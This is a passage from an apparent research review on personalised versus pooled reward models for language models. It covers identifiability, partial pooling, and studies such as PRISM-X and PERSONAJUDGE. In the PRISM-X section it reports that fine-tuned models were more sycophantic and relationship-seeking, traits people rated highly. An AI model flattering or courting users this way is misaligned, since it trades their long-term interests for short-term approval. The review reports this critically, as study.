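The researchers did not make the simulated preferences symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. It is less clear how much, because a single language model produced all the preferences, and two simulated people's chances of choosing an answer differed by only 10 percentage points on average. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated these differences, but this stretched the distribution without making it less symmetric.

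Strong asymmetry can make the sign estimator fail as well as the standard fit. In Aouad's own example of the standard fit failing, 70% of people have a reward difference of 1 in favour of $A$ and the other 30% have one of 10 in favour of $B$. The average favours $B$ by 2.3, but 51% of votes go to $A$. The sign estimator would also pick $A$, because both methods follow the majority of votes on a single pair. The obvious real cases are small groups with a great deal at stake, such as the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

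The paper's general assumption is also slightly too weak for its proof. It requires the rewards for each answer to be symmetric, but the proof needs the differences between answers to be symmetric. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo's rewards differ from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on answer $A$, and by 0, 1 and −1 on answer $B$. Each set is symmetric, but the differences between them are −1, −1 and 2. If $A$'s average reward is 0.1 higher than $B$'s, $A$ still gets only 49% of the votes. The version for linear rewards avoids this by assuming that people's weights are jointly symmetric.

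Anonymous votes can't show whether the assumption holds, because a 51% vote share for $A$ is compatible with almost any distribution of people's chances of choosing $A$. A developer would need at least three choices per person to see whether that distribution is skewed. It could collect these from a small sample and use anonymous votes for everything else.

Other assumptions can have a similar effect. Ge and colleagues give each person a set of weights on an answer's features and require the weights to have the same overall magnitude for everyone, so that nobody cares more in total than anyone else. If the developer can also ask about any combination of features, one choice per person identifies the average weights but not how much people vary. A developer would need to know that variation to avoid answers that some people love and others hate. Two choices per person identify the entire distribution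 of weights.

Asking people to choose among three answers instead of two can also reveal how their preferences differ. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a group in which half the people have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every pair of answers then gets an even vote, just as if everyone were indifferent. But if people choose among three answers with −1, 0 and 1 units of some feature, and their weights on it are 3 and −3, the middle answer gets about 5% of the votes, compared with a third if everyone is indifferent. Under a linear reward model, one choice among three per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights if the answers vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) also proves that three-way choices can identify how people's rewards for different answers are correlated.

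A choice among three answers is a small piece of linked data, since it shows that the same person ranked one answer above two others. But it comes from a single moment, so it can't distinguish lasting differences between people from changes within each person. The middle answer would do just as badly if everyone's weight switched between 3 and −3 from day to day.

### Choosing separately for each person

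If a developer has to give everyone the same answer, and 60% of choices go to $A$, the best it can do is to please 60% of people by giving them $A$. If it can choose separately for each person, it can please each of them with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a game in which the player chooses an answer either before or after learning who the user is. Choosing afterwards is never worse:

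$$\operatorname{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\operatorname{E}[p],\;1-\operatorname{E}[p]\big)$$

Suppose people choose $A$ in 60% of all cases. Giving everyone $A$ would then match 60% of choices. Giving each person the option they choose more often would match 60% if everyone chooses $A$ 60% of the time, 100% if each person's choice is fixed, and 80% if half the people choose $A$ 90% of the time and the other half 30%. A model that gave $A$ at random in 60% of cases, to match the vote, would match only 52% of choices in any of these groups.

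The repeated-choice calculation bounds this gain. Giving each person the answer they chose last time pleases people as often as they agree with themselves, which is $0.52 + 2v$. If that rate is above 60%, choosing separately for each person must be better than giving everyone $A$. No policy can please more than $0.5 + \sqrt{v + 0.01}$ of people. With a self-agreement rate of 70%, choosing separately could therefore please between 70% and 82% of people, and two choices per person can't narrow the range further.

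The gain can also be zero when people differ. If half the group chooses $A$ 70% of the time and the other half chooses it 50% of the time, nobody prefers $B$, so the developer may as well give everyone $A$. The gain would have been large on the hard kidney question in Boerstler's study, because the vote was nearly even but most people had a clear favourite.

To achieve this gain, the developer needs information about the user it is serving. Judgements linked to individual annotators can show that people differ without showing what a new user wants. Barreto and colleagues therefore distinguish between predicting a known rater's answers to new questions and predicting a new person's answers. For new people, they prove an upper bound on the model's error that shrinks as the number of raters grows, but doesn't shrink to zero as the existing raters make more judgements.

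For a fixed total number of judgements, the bound is lowest when the developer draws a rater afresh for each one. This can still provide the several choices per person that are needed, because the same rater can be drawn more than once, and the code then links their judgements. The codes would be useless in a population so large that nobody was drawn twice.

Barreto and colleagues also show that when people agree, a model that ignores who is judging is often better. It can represent their shared preferences equally well and typically needs less data.

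### Predicting how a person will change

Suppose nobody wavers and $A$ gets 60% of the vote both this year and next. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 20% of $A$'s supporters moved to $B$ and 30% of $B$'s moved to $A$, which is 12% of the group in each direction. Anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases. If the same people vote in both years, linking each person's votes would distinguish them, because 100% of people repeat their choice in the first case and 76% in the second.

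With two dated choices per person, a developer can tell how often people in the group change their preferences, as long as nobody's choices vary while their preferences stay the same. Otherwise, the developer needs several choices from each person on each occasion to separate lasting changes from inconsistency.

None of this shows whether Ana will be among those who change. To predict that, a developer needs a series of her own choices, or good evidence that people in her situation change in the same way. Comparing different people on one day is a poor substitute, because people who like more detail than others do may also like chat less, even if each person likes chat more at times when they want more detail.

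Dated anonymous votes are enough to track how individuals' preferences change if everyone changes in the same way, as when the whole group tires of flattery at the same rate. But we can't tell from the votes alone whether everyone did change in the same way. Even an unlimited record of one person's past choices predicts their future ones only if the way they change stays the same.

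## Using the group's data to estimate one person

A model of Ana's individual preferences can use other people's choices as well as her own, because she probably resembles them in some respects. How much weight their choices deserve depends on how much people differ and how much her own judgements reveal.

### Sixteen judgements

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much weight Ana puts on detail. The true weight has a variance of 0.25 across people. One judgement has an error variance of 4, so the average of $n$ judgements has an error variance of $4/n$. The figure of 4 is realistic for choices, because the Bradley-Terry model gives roughly that error variance per choice when the two answers differ by one unit of detail and Ana is close to undecided.

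If the developer ignores Ana's judgements and assumes she is average, the expected squared error is 0.25. Using only the average of her $n$ judgements gives an expected squared error of $4/n$, so the two methods are equally accurate at 16 judgements.

Partial pooling combines them. Let $m$ be the group average, $\bar y_u$ the average of person $u$'s own $n$ judgements, $\tau^2$ the variance between people and $\sigma^2$ the error variance of one judgement. The best weighted average is

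$$\hat\theta_u = w\,\bar y_u + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

and its expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

With 16 judgements, Ana's own average is as accurate as the group average, so each gets half the weight. Their errors are independent, so averaging them halves the error to $1/(4+4) = 0.125$.

| Judgements by Ana | Error of group average | Error of her own average | Error of partial pooling | Weight on her own average |
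|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.235 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 80% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 94% |

In general, a person's own average becomes more accurate than the group's after $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ judgements. That would take 4 judgements if the variance between people were 1, and 64 if it were 0.0625. If people didn't differ at all, the group average would be exactly right and Ana's judgements would add only noise. Partial pooling is at least as accurate as either alternative in each case, provided the developer knows the two variances. Estimating $\tau^2$ separately from $\sigma^2$ requires at least two judgements from some of the people.

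That guarantee holds on average across people, but not for every person. With 16 judgements per person, partial pooling moves each person's estimate halfway towards the group average. If true weights follow a normal curve, about 8% of people are so far from the average that using only their own judgements would give a better estimate than partial pooling. For another 44%, who are close to the average, the group average itself would be the better estimate. The developer usually can't tell in advance who these people are.

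### Shared features and personal weights

No one makes enough choices to fit a large neural network from scratch, so personalised reward models share most of their parameters across users. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, an early example, Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) learned a short list of numbers for each known user along with the rest of the model. New users got a generic list, so the model was not personalised to them.

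Barreto and colleagues designed their model to adapt to newcomers. It gives each answer a score on $d$ features, and each person has a weight for each feature:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone. The researchers took Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model from Google, and replaced its last layer with $d$ outputs, one for each feature. They then trained the features and all the raters' weights together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Raters don't have to explain their preferences, and nobody has to name the features in advance.

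For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick, well understood and free of suboptimal local optima. A model with too few features can't represent how people differ, but adding too many can turn it into a separate model for each rater, leaving nothing useful to apply to anyone else.

The error bound from Barreto and colleagues favours extra raters over extra judgements by the same raters, and its formula shows by how much. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ judgements, its main term is proportional to

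$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $W$ is the average variance of the model's loss within a rater and $B$ is the variance of the average loss between raters. Suppose the two are equal and the developer can afford 10,000 judgements. This term is about three times smaller with 1,000 raters who make 10 judgements each than with 100 raters who make 100 each.

The researchers tested the model on simulated people whose preferences depended on 13 qualities of an answer, such as length, use of adverbs, or use of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each person either liked or disliked each quality, which allows 8,192 different people, and always chose the answer with the higher total score. The model had to learn its own features from these choices. Given ten choices from each of 500 new people, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of their preferences on other pairs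 of answers. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance with the same ten choices in their prompts, though tastes such as a liking for adverbs may be unusually hard to guess.

A simpler method also failed. The researchers fitted an ordinary pooled model and then adapted only its last layer to each new person, which did no better than the unadapted model. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length cancels out of the pooled reward, so training does little to make the model represent length. A developer who wants to personalise the model later may therefore need to know who made each judgement while the model is still learning its features.

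The simulated people suited the model well because their preferences really were weighted sums of a few features. In a second test, which also involved no individual people, publicly available reward models stood in for users. The personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases after 50 choices, but the researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority.

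### Other ways to borrow from the group

Low-rank factorisation starts with a large fixed set of features, such as the 4,096 numbers a language model uses to represent an answer. It assumes that each person's weights on these features are a combination of a few shared patterns. With eight patterns, the developer estimates eight numbers per person instead of 4,096.

LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, works like this but requires each person's weights on the patterns to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with a single pattern it can't represent two people with opposite tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of such people. LoRe predicted 51% of their choices with one pattern and 89% with two, while a model that allowed negative weights reached 89% with one.

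Latent-variable models skip the logistic regression. In variational preference learning, a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues, a neural network reads a person's earlier choices and summarises them in a few numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also estimate how uncertain that summary is. Each choice $i$ yields a guess $\mu_i$ about the person with a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the method combines them as

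$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

This is the same kind of weighting as in partial pooling, but applied to one person's choices. The method uses the group by comparing the result with several preference styles that everyone shares and giving more weight to the closer ones.

The method also makes weaker predictions for someone whose weights are spread over several styles that disagree about a pair. That is sensible if the spread comes from a lack of data. But some people have a settled mixture of tastes, and the method's predictions for them will be too weak.

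On simulated users with very diverse preferences, Lee and colleagues' method predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a pooled model. The four older personalised methods in the comparison all did worse than the pooled model, at 81.1% to 89.3%. One of them scored 94.4% on users from its training data but 81.1% on new users, so high accuracy on known users doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new ones. The methods differed much less on choices by real people.

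A language model can also infer someone's preferences from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that this can't work in general from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The proof covers a model with one simplified attention layer, which in effect averages the examples and multiplies the result by fixed numbers.

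Suppose, for example, that all pairs differ by one unit of a single feature. The average given to the model for a person with weight $\theta$ is then $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which levels off as $\theta$ grows, from 0.46 for a weight of 1 to only 0.91 for a weight of 3. A multiplier that gives the first person the correct weight gives the second a weight of 1.96 instead of 3, so the model predicts that the second person will choose the answer with more of the feature 88% of the time instead of 95%.

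Logistic regression on the same choices, however, would recover both weights, so the theorem shows a limit of that architecture, not of choice data. Sun and colleagues overcome this limit by adding response times, which carry information about preference strength.

### Separating the shared part from the personal part

If a personalised model predicts well, the credit may belong to what it learned about everybody. Eldagla and colleagues designed a method that measures the two contributions separately. It splits each person's weights on the shared patterns into a population part $\bar w$ and a personal part $\delta_u$:

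$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers that represents the answer, and $V$ holds the shared patterns. A penalty on large $\delta_u$ pulls each person's estimate towards the population's, as partial pooling does. A heavy penalty corresponds to assuming that people differ little. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single model for everyone, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal parts contribute.

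The personal parts of the model contributed nothing measurable to its accuracy. The researchers used choices by 200 people from Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, with a median of 225 pairs per person. An existing pooled reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the new method predicted about 67%. The personal parts changed that accuracy by −0.0007 (standard deviation 0.0019), less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the penalty or looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs made no difference.

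The researchers then fitted the shared parts to 140 people and tried to adapt the model to the other 60.

| Choices used to adapt | Accuracy with the population part only | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Ideal partial pooling wouldn't lose accuracy on average, because it would give five choices very little weight. The small losses here suggest that the penalty was too light for so little data, although they are close in size to the variation between repeated runs.

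To check that the method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data in which they had planted some. They simulated 60 people with distinct tastes, and in one run a model of each person's own preferences predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single model for everyone. They also inserted opposite preferences for two groups into the PRISM dataset. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM's roughly 46 ratings per person were enough to reveal a strong difference between people.

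But the researchers defined the planted preferences in terms of the same 4,096 numbers that the method used, so recovering them can't show whether those numbers capture what real people disagree about. The numbers came from a pooled reward model, and Barreto and colleagues found that adapting the last layer of a pooled model gained nothing even when people's tastes differed sharply. The planted preferences were also strong, whereas real ones may be weak or may vary from topic to topic. The result is good evidence that this kind of model gains nothing from personal weights on these data, but weaker evidence that the people had no lasting differences.

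The comparison also revealed a fault in earlier results. The published code for LoRe stored rejected answers in a different format from chosen ones, with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could identify the rejected answer without learning anything about preferences. Correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### How varied the raters need to be

The quality of shared features is limited by the choices used to learn them. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks how varied people must be for a model to learn the features efficiently. Kang assumes a fixed set of users, each with fixed weights on features that the model doesn't yet know. In each round, a user chooses among answers to a prompt, and the developer refits the features and everyone's weights. The loss in a round is the reward of the answer that is best for the user minus the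 reward of the answer the model ranks first.

Suppose the model has the weights almost right but the features wrong, and let $g$ be the error in an answer's features. If $\lambda_u$ is the list of person $u$'s weights, the error changes that person's reward by $\lambda_u^\top g$. The average squared change across people is

$$g^\top G\,g, \qquad G = \operatorname{E}_u\big[\lambda_u\lambda_u^\top\big]$$

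Kang's diversity condition requires this quantity, averaged over prompts and answers, to stay above some positive number for every error that would noticeably change which answers the model recommends, so any mistake that matters has to show up in somebody's choices. The condition holds if people's weights point in as many independent directions as there are features, even if people don't disagree about any particular answer. For example, weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover two features even though both people like both features.

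The paper's main theorem is that if the condition holds, the total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. If the condition fails, no method in a broad class can guarantee this, and the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For data the developer has already collected, the number of judgements needed to bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

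The "only if" half is weaker than it appears. Kang assumes that the possible models form a closed and bounded set and that everyone's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under these assumptions, any error large enough to change the recommendations also makes the observed choices measurably less probable. Intuitively, an error that changes nobody's rewards can't change anybody's best answer. Another theorem in the appendix proves that the lemma's conclusion is equivalent to the diversity condition, so the assumptions already guarantee diversity, and the theorem about what happens without it has no cases to apply to.

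The proof shows only that learning succeeds for a fixed set of users whose preferences fit the model exactly. It doesn't cover new users, for whom diversity among the existing users matters most. If no existing user cares about humour, the model can serve them all perfectly without learning anything about humour, but it then can't represent a new user who cares about it.

A fixed limit on the total loss can also be very large. In Kang's simulations with ten users and ten features, most mistakes came early, but the last ones came after roughly 10,000 to 38,000 choices per person. Each setting had only one run. The theory was meant to help explain why personalised models beat pooled ones in some studies and not in others. When they don't, too little data or a poor set of features seems a more likely explanation than too little diversity.

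### People whose preferences don't fit

Suppose Dana mainly cares whether an answer cites its sources, and none of the raters did. The model has no feature for citations but has one for detail, and answers with citations tend to be more detailed. After a few dozen of her choices, the model will give Dana a high weight on detail and favour long answers, with or without sources. More choices will make that estimate more precise but not correct, because no set of weights on the existing features describes her.

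If the model often mispredicts Dana's choices, it may fit her poorly, or she may be choosing inconsistently. Asking her the same questions again can distinguish the two. If she gives the same answer 95% of the time, but the model predicts only 65% of her choices, the model is missing something about her. The developer could then add a feature, or fit a separate model to her choices if there are enough of them.

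A fixed personal weight also assumes that a person's preferences don't change, and Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. Suppose Ana's weight on detail rises by 1 halfway through her 16 judgements. The average of all 16 is then 0.5 below her new weight, which raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. Using only the last eight judgements would give the same error.

If she made 64 judgements, with the change again halfway through, the error would be 0.31 using all of them and 0.125 using only the last 32. Assuming that a person has stayed the same can therefore add more error when a developer has more data about them.

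## Personalised against pooled models in tests with people

The most direct way to test a personalised model is to fit it to someone's preferences and then ask that person whether they like it better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 people born in 52 countries, about 42% of them in the United Kingdom or the United States.

### Four models in a blind comparison

All 530 people had taken part in PRISM in 2023, when they wrote their own prompts, rated answers from up to four language models at a time, and continued each conversation with the model they rated highest. About 22 months later, they compared four new models without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Llama, Meta's open language model.

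| Model | What it used | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | PRISM ratings, linked to each person | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | The same ratings, without the links | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | Nothing from PRISM | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | A description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Each participant had four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening prompt, saw an answer from each of four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for each.

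The personalised model used the method of Li, Lipton and Leqi. Each person has a weight for each of ten shared components, and the weighted combination acts like ten extra words in front of the prompt. Half of the training loss used the person's own weights and half used a generic set, so the model also learned a lot from the group.

### A gap of 1.46 points

Training on pooled preferences produced about three-quarters of the personalised model's gain over the generic one. The personalised model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. Ratings varied by about 22 points for reasons other than the model, the topic or how generously a person usually rated.

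| Measure | Personalised compared with pooled | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 12% higher odds | 0.054 |
| Ranked best after the conversation | 6% higher odds | 0.31 |
| Overall rating | +1.46 points | 0.035 |
| How engaging it was | +1.77 points | 0.018 |
| How personalised it felt | +1.45 points | 0.040 |
| Willingness to pay | +$0.10 a week | 0.052 |

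All six measures favour the personalised model, but they are not independent, because they come from the same people and mostly the same conversations.

Technical failures make the rating gap less certain. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had the most of these. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. The gap is 1.46 points in a regression that adjusts for errors, but it falls to about 0.9 if the affected conversations are left out instead, 0.7 if every round with an error is left out, and 0.4 if every person who met an error is left out. With a standard error of about 0.7, none of these three smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero. The lead in first choices is more certain, since the shares of 31.8% and 28.5% already exclude rounds with errors.

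The gap is also an average over people, so some could have gained a lot while others lost. The regression allows for some participants rating more generously than others, but it has a single personalisation effect for everyone. Four rounds per person are too few to tell who gained, but a regression that let the effect differ between participants could estimate how much the gains vary.

### More of what most people reward

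Both fine-tuned models gave longer first answers, averaging about 355 characters against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the pooled model had almost no advantage over the generic one on first answers (odds ratio 1.02), while the personalised model kept a small one (1.14). Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the personal weights capture more than a taste for long answers. The sign is weak because, with the same adjustment, the pooled and personalised models were equally likely to be ranked best after the full conversation.

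Length also explains most of the prompted model's poor result. Its odds of being the favourite were 20% lower than the generic model's before adjusting for length and only 2% lower after. The prompts were simple and the models had 8 or 70 billion parameters, so this comparison is a poor guide to large commercial assistants, which mostly personalise through prompts and stored memories.

Fine-tuning also changed the content of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the fine-tuned models were 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a companion more than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait. If those associations were causal, the three traits and the extra length would account for about 6 of the roughly 7 points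 between the two fine-tuned models and the other two. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people rate highly in a short test may be bad for them over months of use.

The personalised model scored highest of the four on all three traits, so its slim lead over the pooled model may come from giving everybody more of what most people reward, rather than from fitting each person. PRISM-X had no control that could test this, such as having Ana talk to the personalised model with Ben's weights in place of her own. If she liked it just as much, her own weights would contain nothing useful about her in particular.

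### Other people's examples as a control

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind, though for predicting judgements rather than producing answers. Trained annotators compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and could choose either answer or "neutral". For each of the two criteria, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs each. Language models then received one to eight of an annotator's judgements and predicted others by the same person. In the control, the examples came from someone else.

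Giving the models examples of an annotator's own judgements raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness, to 47.7%, and by 4.4 points on helpfulness, to 51.5%. Both gains are statistically significant. Random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. The examples contained equal numbers of neutral judgements and preferences where possible, so the models could not just rely on how often the annotator stayed neutral.

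But the language models did not clearly do better than a much cruder personal model, which always guesses the label that the annotator uses most. They were 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and chance could explain either difference. The crude rule does well because some people choose "neutral" far more often than others. Among the ten annotators who judged both criteria, the rate of neutral answers on one correlated at 0.73 with the rate on the other. Some of the stable differences between annotators may therefore reflect how they use the response options rather than which answers they prefer.

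Explanations helped more than judgements alone. The recommended model reached 58.1% on harmlessness with eight examples and the annotator's spoken reasons for each, compared with 48.2% with no examples. Recording the reasons took about five minutes per pair, compared with one minute for the judgement itself.

In one of the paper's comparisons, the majority label among a pair's three annotators matched an individual's judgement 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, while the language models matched it 49% and 53% of the time on the same pairs. The majority's figures are inflated because the individual's own label is one of the three. If three people chose labels at random, each would match their majority 71% of the time, not counting pairs on which all three differed.

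A fairer group prediction would use only somebody else's label. Judging by the published figures, one other annotator's label would match the individual's about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. That is more accurate than the language models on harmlessness and equally accurate on helpfulness. But it requires someone else to have already judged the same pair, which a developer cannot count on for a new answer.

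### Five explanations for the small gap

If personalisation really added so little in PRISM-X, there are several possible reasons, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People differ little on these tasks | People agree with strangers almost as often as with themselves | Giving each person the same comparisons several times |
| Too little data per person | The gap grows with the number of ratings per person | Retraining on half of each person's ratings, or on people with thousands |
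| A small model and one method | Other models or methods find a larger gap in the same ratings | Comparing several of them on the same people |
| Prompts reveal who is asking | The gap grows when everybody uses the same prompts | Assigning prompts at random |
| Preferences moved after 2023 | The personalised model leads by more on choices from 2023 | Holding out some 2023 ratings, then refitting the weights to newer ones |

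**People differ little on these tasks.** Both studies told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, which removes much of the room for disagreement about length, a common source of disputes in Zhang and colleagues' data. The topic may also affect how much people disagree. The regression coefficients imply that participants rated the personalised model 0.3 points below the pooled one when they could talk about anything, but 1.6 points above it on emotional wellbeing, 1.8 on values and 2.7 on controversial subjects. This order would be expected if people differ most about controversial subjects, but differences this large could easily be chance.

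**Too little data per person.** Eldagla and colleagues' tests suggest that PRISM has enough ratings per person to reveal strong preferences, but probably not subtle ones. However, they found no benefit from personal weights in a dataset with far more choices per person, which counts against this explanation, at least for their kind of model.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with nearly 2,000 training examples per annotator. They sorted 21 annotators into two groups and fitted a reward model to each group. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a pooled model. All three barely beat chance, so they had probably learned too little for the comparison to mean much, but the dataset would suit a better test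 because it has so many judgements from each annotator.

PRISM-X tested only one way of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, with ten weights per person. Other methods may not do better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers to real users' questions. One answer in each pair met a list of that user's needs, and the other was written to avoid them. Five reward models that the researchers fine-tuned, most of them designed for personalisation, scored between 49% and 68%, below most general-purpose reward models. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so methods that learn from a person's history had very little data to learn from.

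The best model on the benchmark reached only 75.94%, but by default the models saw no information about the user. They could still beat chance because the answers that met the user's needs were also slightly better in general, with average helpfulness scores of about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers. The figure therefore measures how often the generally better answer also meets the person's needs, not how well the models can use knowledge of that person.

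Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who ask about similar things may also like similar answers. A pooled model could then learn to use one tone for questions about prayer and another for questions about tax, and so personalise its answers without knowing who is asking. This would be a form of conditional ergodicity, with the prompt as the control. In the kidney-allocation study, by contrast, everyone chose between the same kinds of patients, so the questions gave no information about who was answering.

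The pattern across topics fits this explanation as well as it fits the first. People who can talk about anything probably reveal more about themselves in their choice of subject, which would help the pooled model most in the round where the gap disappeared. Assigning prompts at random would distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove this clue without making people more alike.

Participants reread the description of an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, about 47% did, mostly lightly. Of 20 themes in the descriptions, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of people. Over the same period, the share of people who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

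That is good evidence against a wholesale change of mind, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes that would affect a reward model. In many of the descriptions, people ask for things like honesty or a lack of bias. Ana could keep endorsing those words for years while coming to prefer shorter answers or less chat. People may also tend to agree with a statement they know they wrote. The newer ratings allow a stronger test, because researchers can refit each person's weights to some of those ratings and check whether predictions of the rest improve.

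The control with swapped weights should come before any of these tests. If Ben's weights suited Ana as well as her own, the method would have captured nothing personal, and the explanations would have to explain why there was no gap.

### Simulated users

Many tests of personalised models use simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues tested this practice by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details, values and description of an ideal AI. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

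| Who ranked the models | Rank correlation with the participant's ranking | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The participant, judged by their own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A rank correlation of 0.22 means the two rankings put about 61% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.57 means about 78%. The 0.57 benchmark compares a participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same round, so it measures consistency over minutes. A ranking made on another day would probably have matched those ratings less well.

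By the regression's estimates, about 33% of participants' rankings put the personalised model first. A rule that always named that model as the favourite, whoever the participant was, would therefore have been right slightly more often than the simulated users who held their own conversations.

As a group, though, the simulated users did well. The four models' estimated popularity among them had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the models' popularity among real people. A correlation this high is easy to reach with only four models, two of them clearly better liked. It also requires no knowledge of individuals, since GPT-4o largely shared the participants' average taste for long, specific and flattering answers. The simulated users who read the real conversations still ranked the top two in the wrong order, with the pooled model above the personalised one.

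The simulated users' errors were partly systematic. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model shown first as the best 45% of the time and the one shown last only 7% of the time. Real participants had no bias of that size. Shuffling the order removes this effect from the average, but each simulated person's ranking still depends heavily on the order. The simulated users also talked about more similar topics than real people did, and they often repeated phrases from their profiles.

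These faults could bias a test of personalisation in either direction. Simulated users who are too alike give a personalised model little to learn. But if simulated users follow a written profile more faithfully than people follow their own stated preferences, a method that infers the profile will look better than it would in practice. The second possibility fits Lee and colleagues' results, in which methods differed much less on real people's choices.

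Simulations are still useful for checking whether a method can recover preferences that the researchers planted, as Eldagla and colleagues did, but they can't establish how much real users would gain. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may imitate people better. Researchers who want to rely on simulations could first compare the simulated individual judgements with those of a few hundred real people, since a simulation can correctly identify the most popular model and still fail to predict what any one person likes.

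## Whether a reward model has to describe anyone

In tests with people, personalised reward models have so far performed only slightly better than pooled ones. Whether developers should want them anyway depends on what a reward model is for, because a pooled model's failure to describe any actual person is a flaw only if the developer needed it to do so.

### The case for personal targets

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for training language models on each person's preferences instead of everybody's combined. The case has five premises:

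1. People want different things from an answer, and much of their disagreement reflects taste, expertise and values instead of mistakes.
2. No way of combining their preferences is neutral between values.
3. Pooling therefore serves an "average user" who may not exist, and fails people in the minority most.
4. Personalising helps those people without making anyone else worse off.
5. The risks of personalising are manageable if some behaviour stays the same for everyone.

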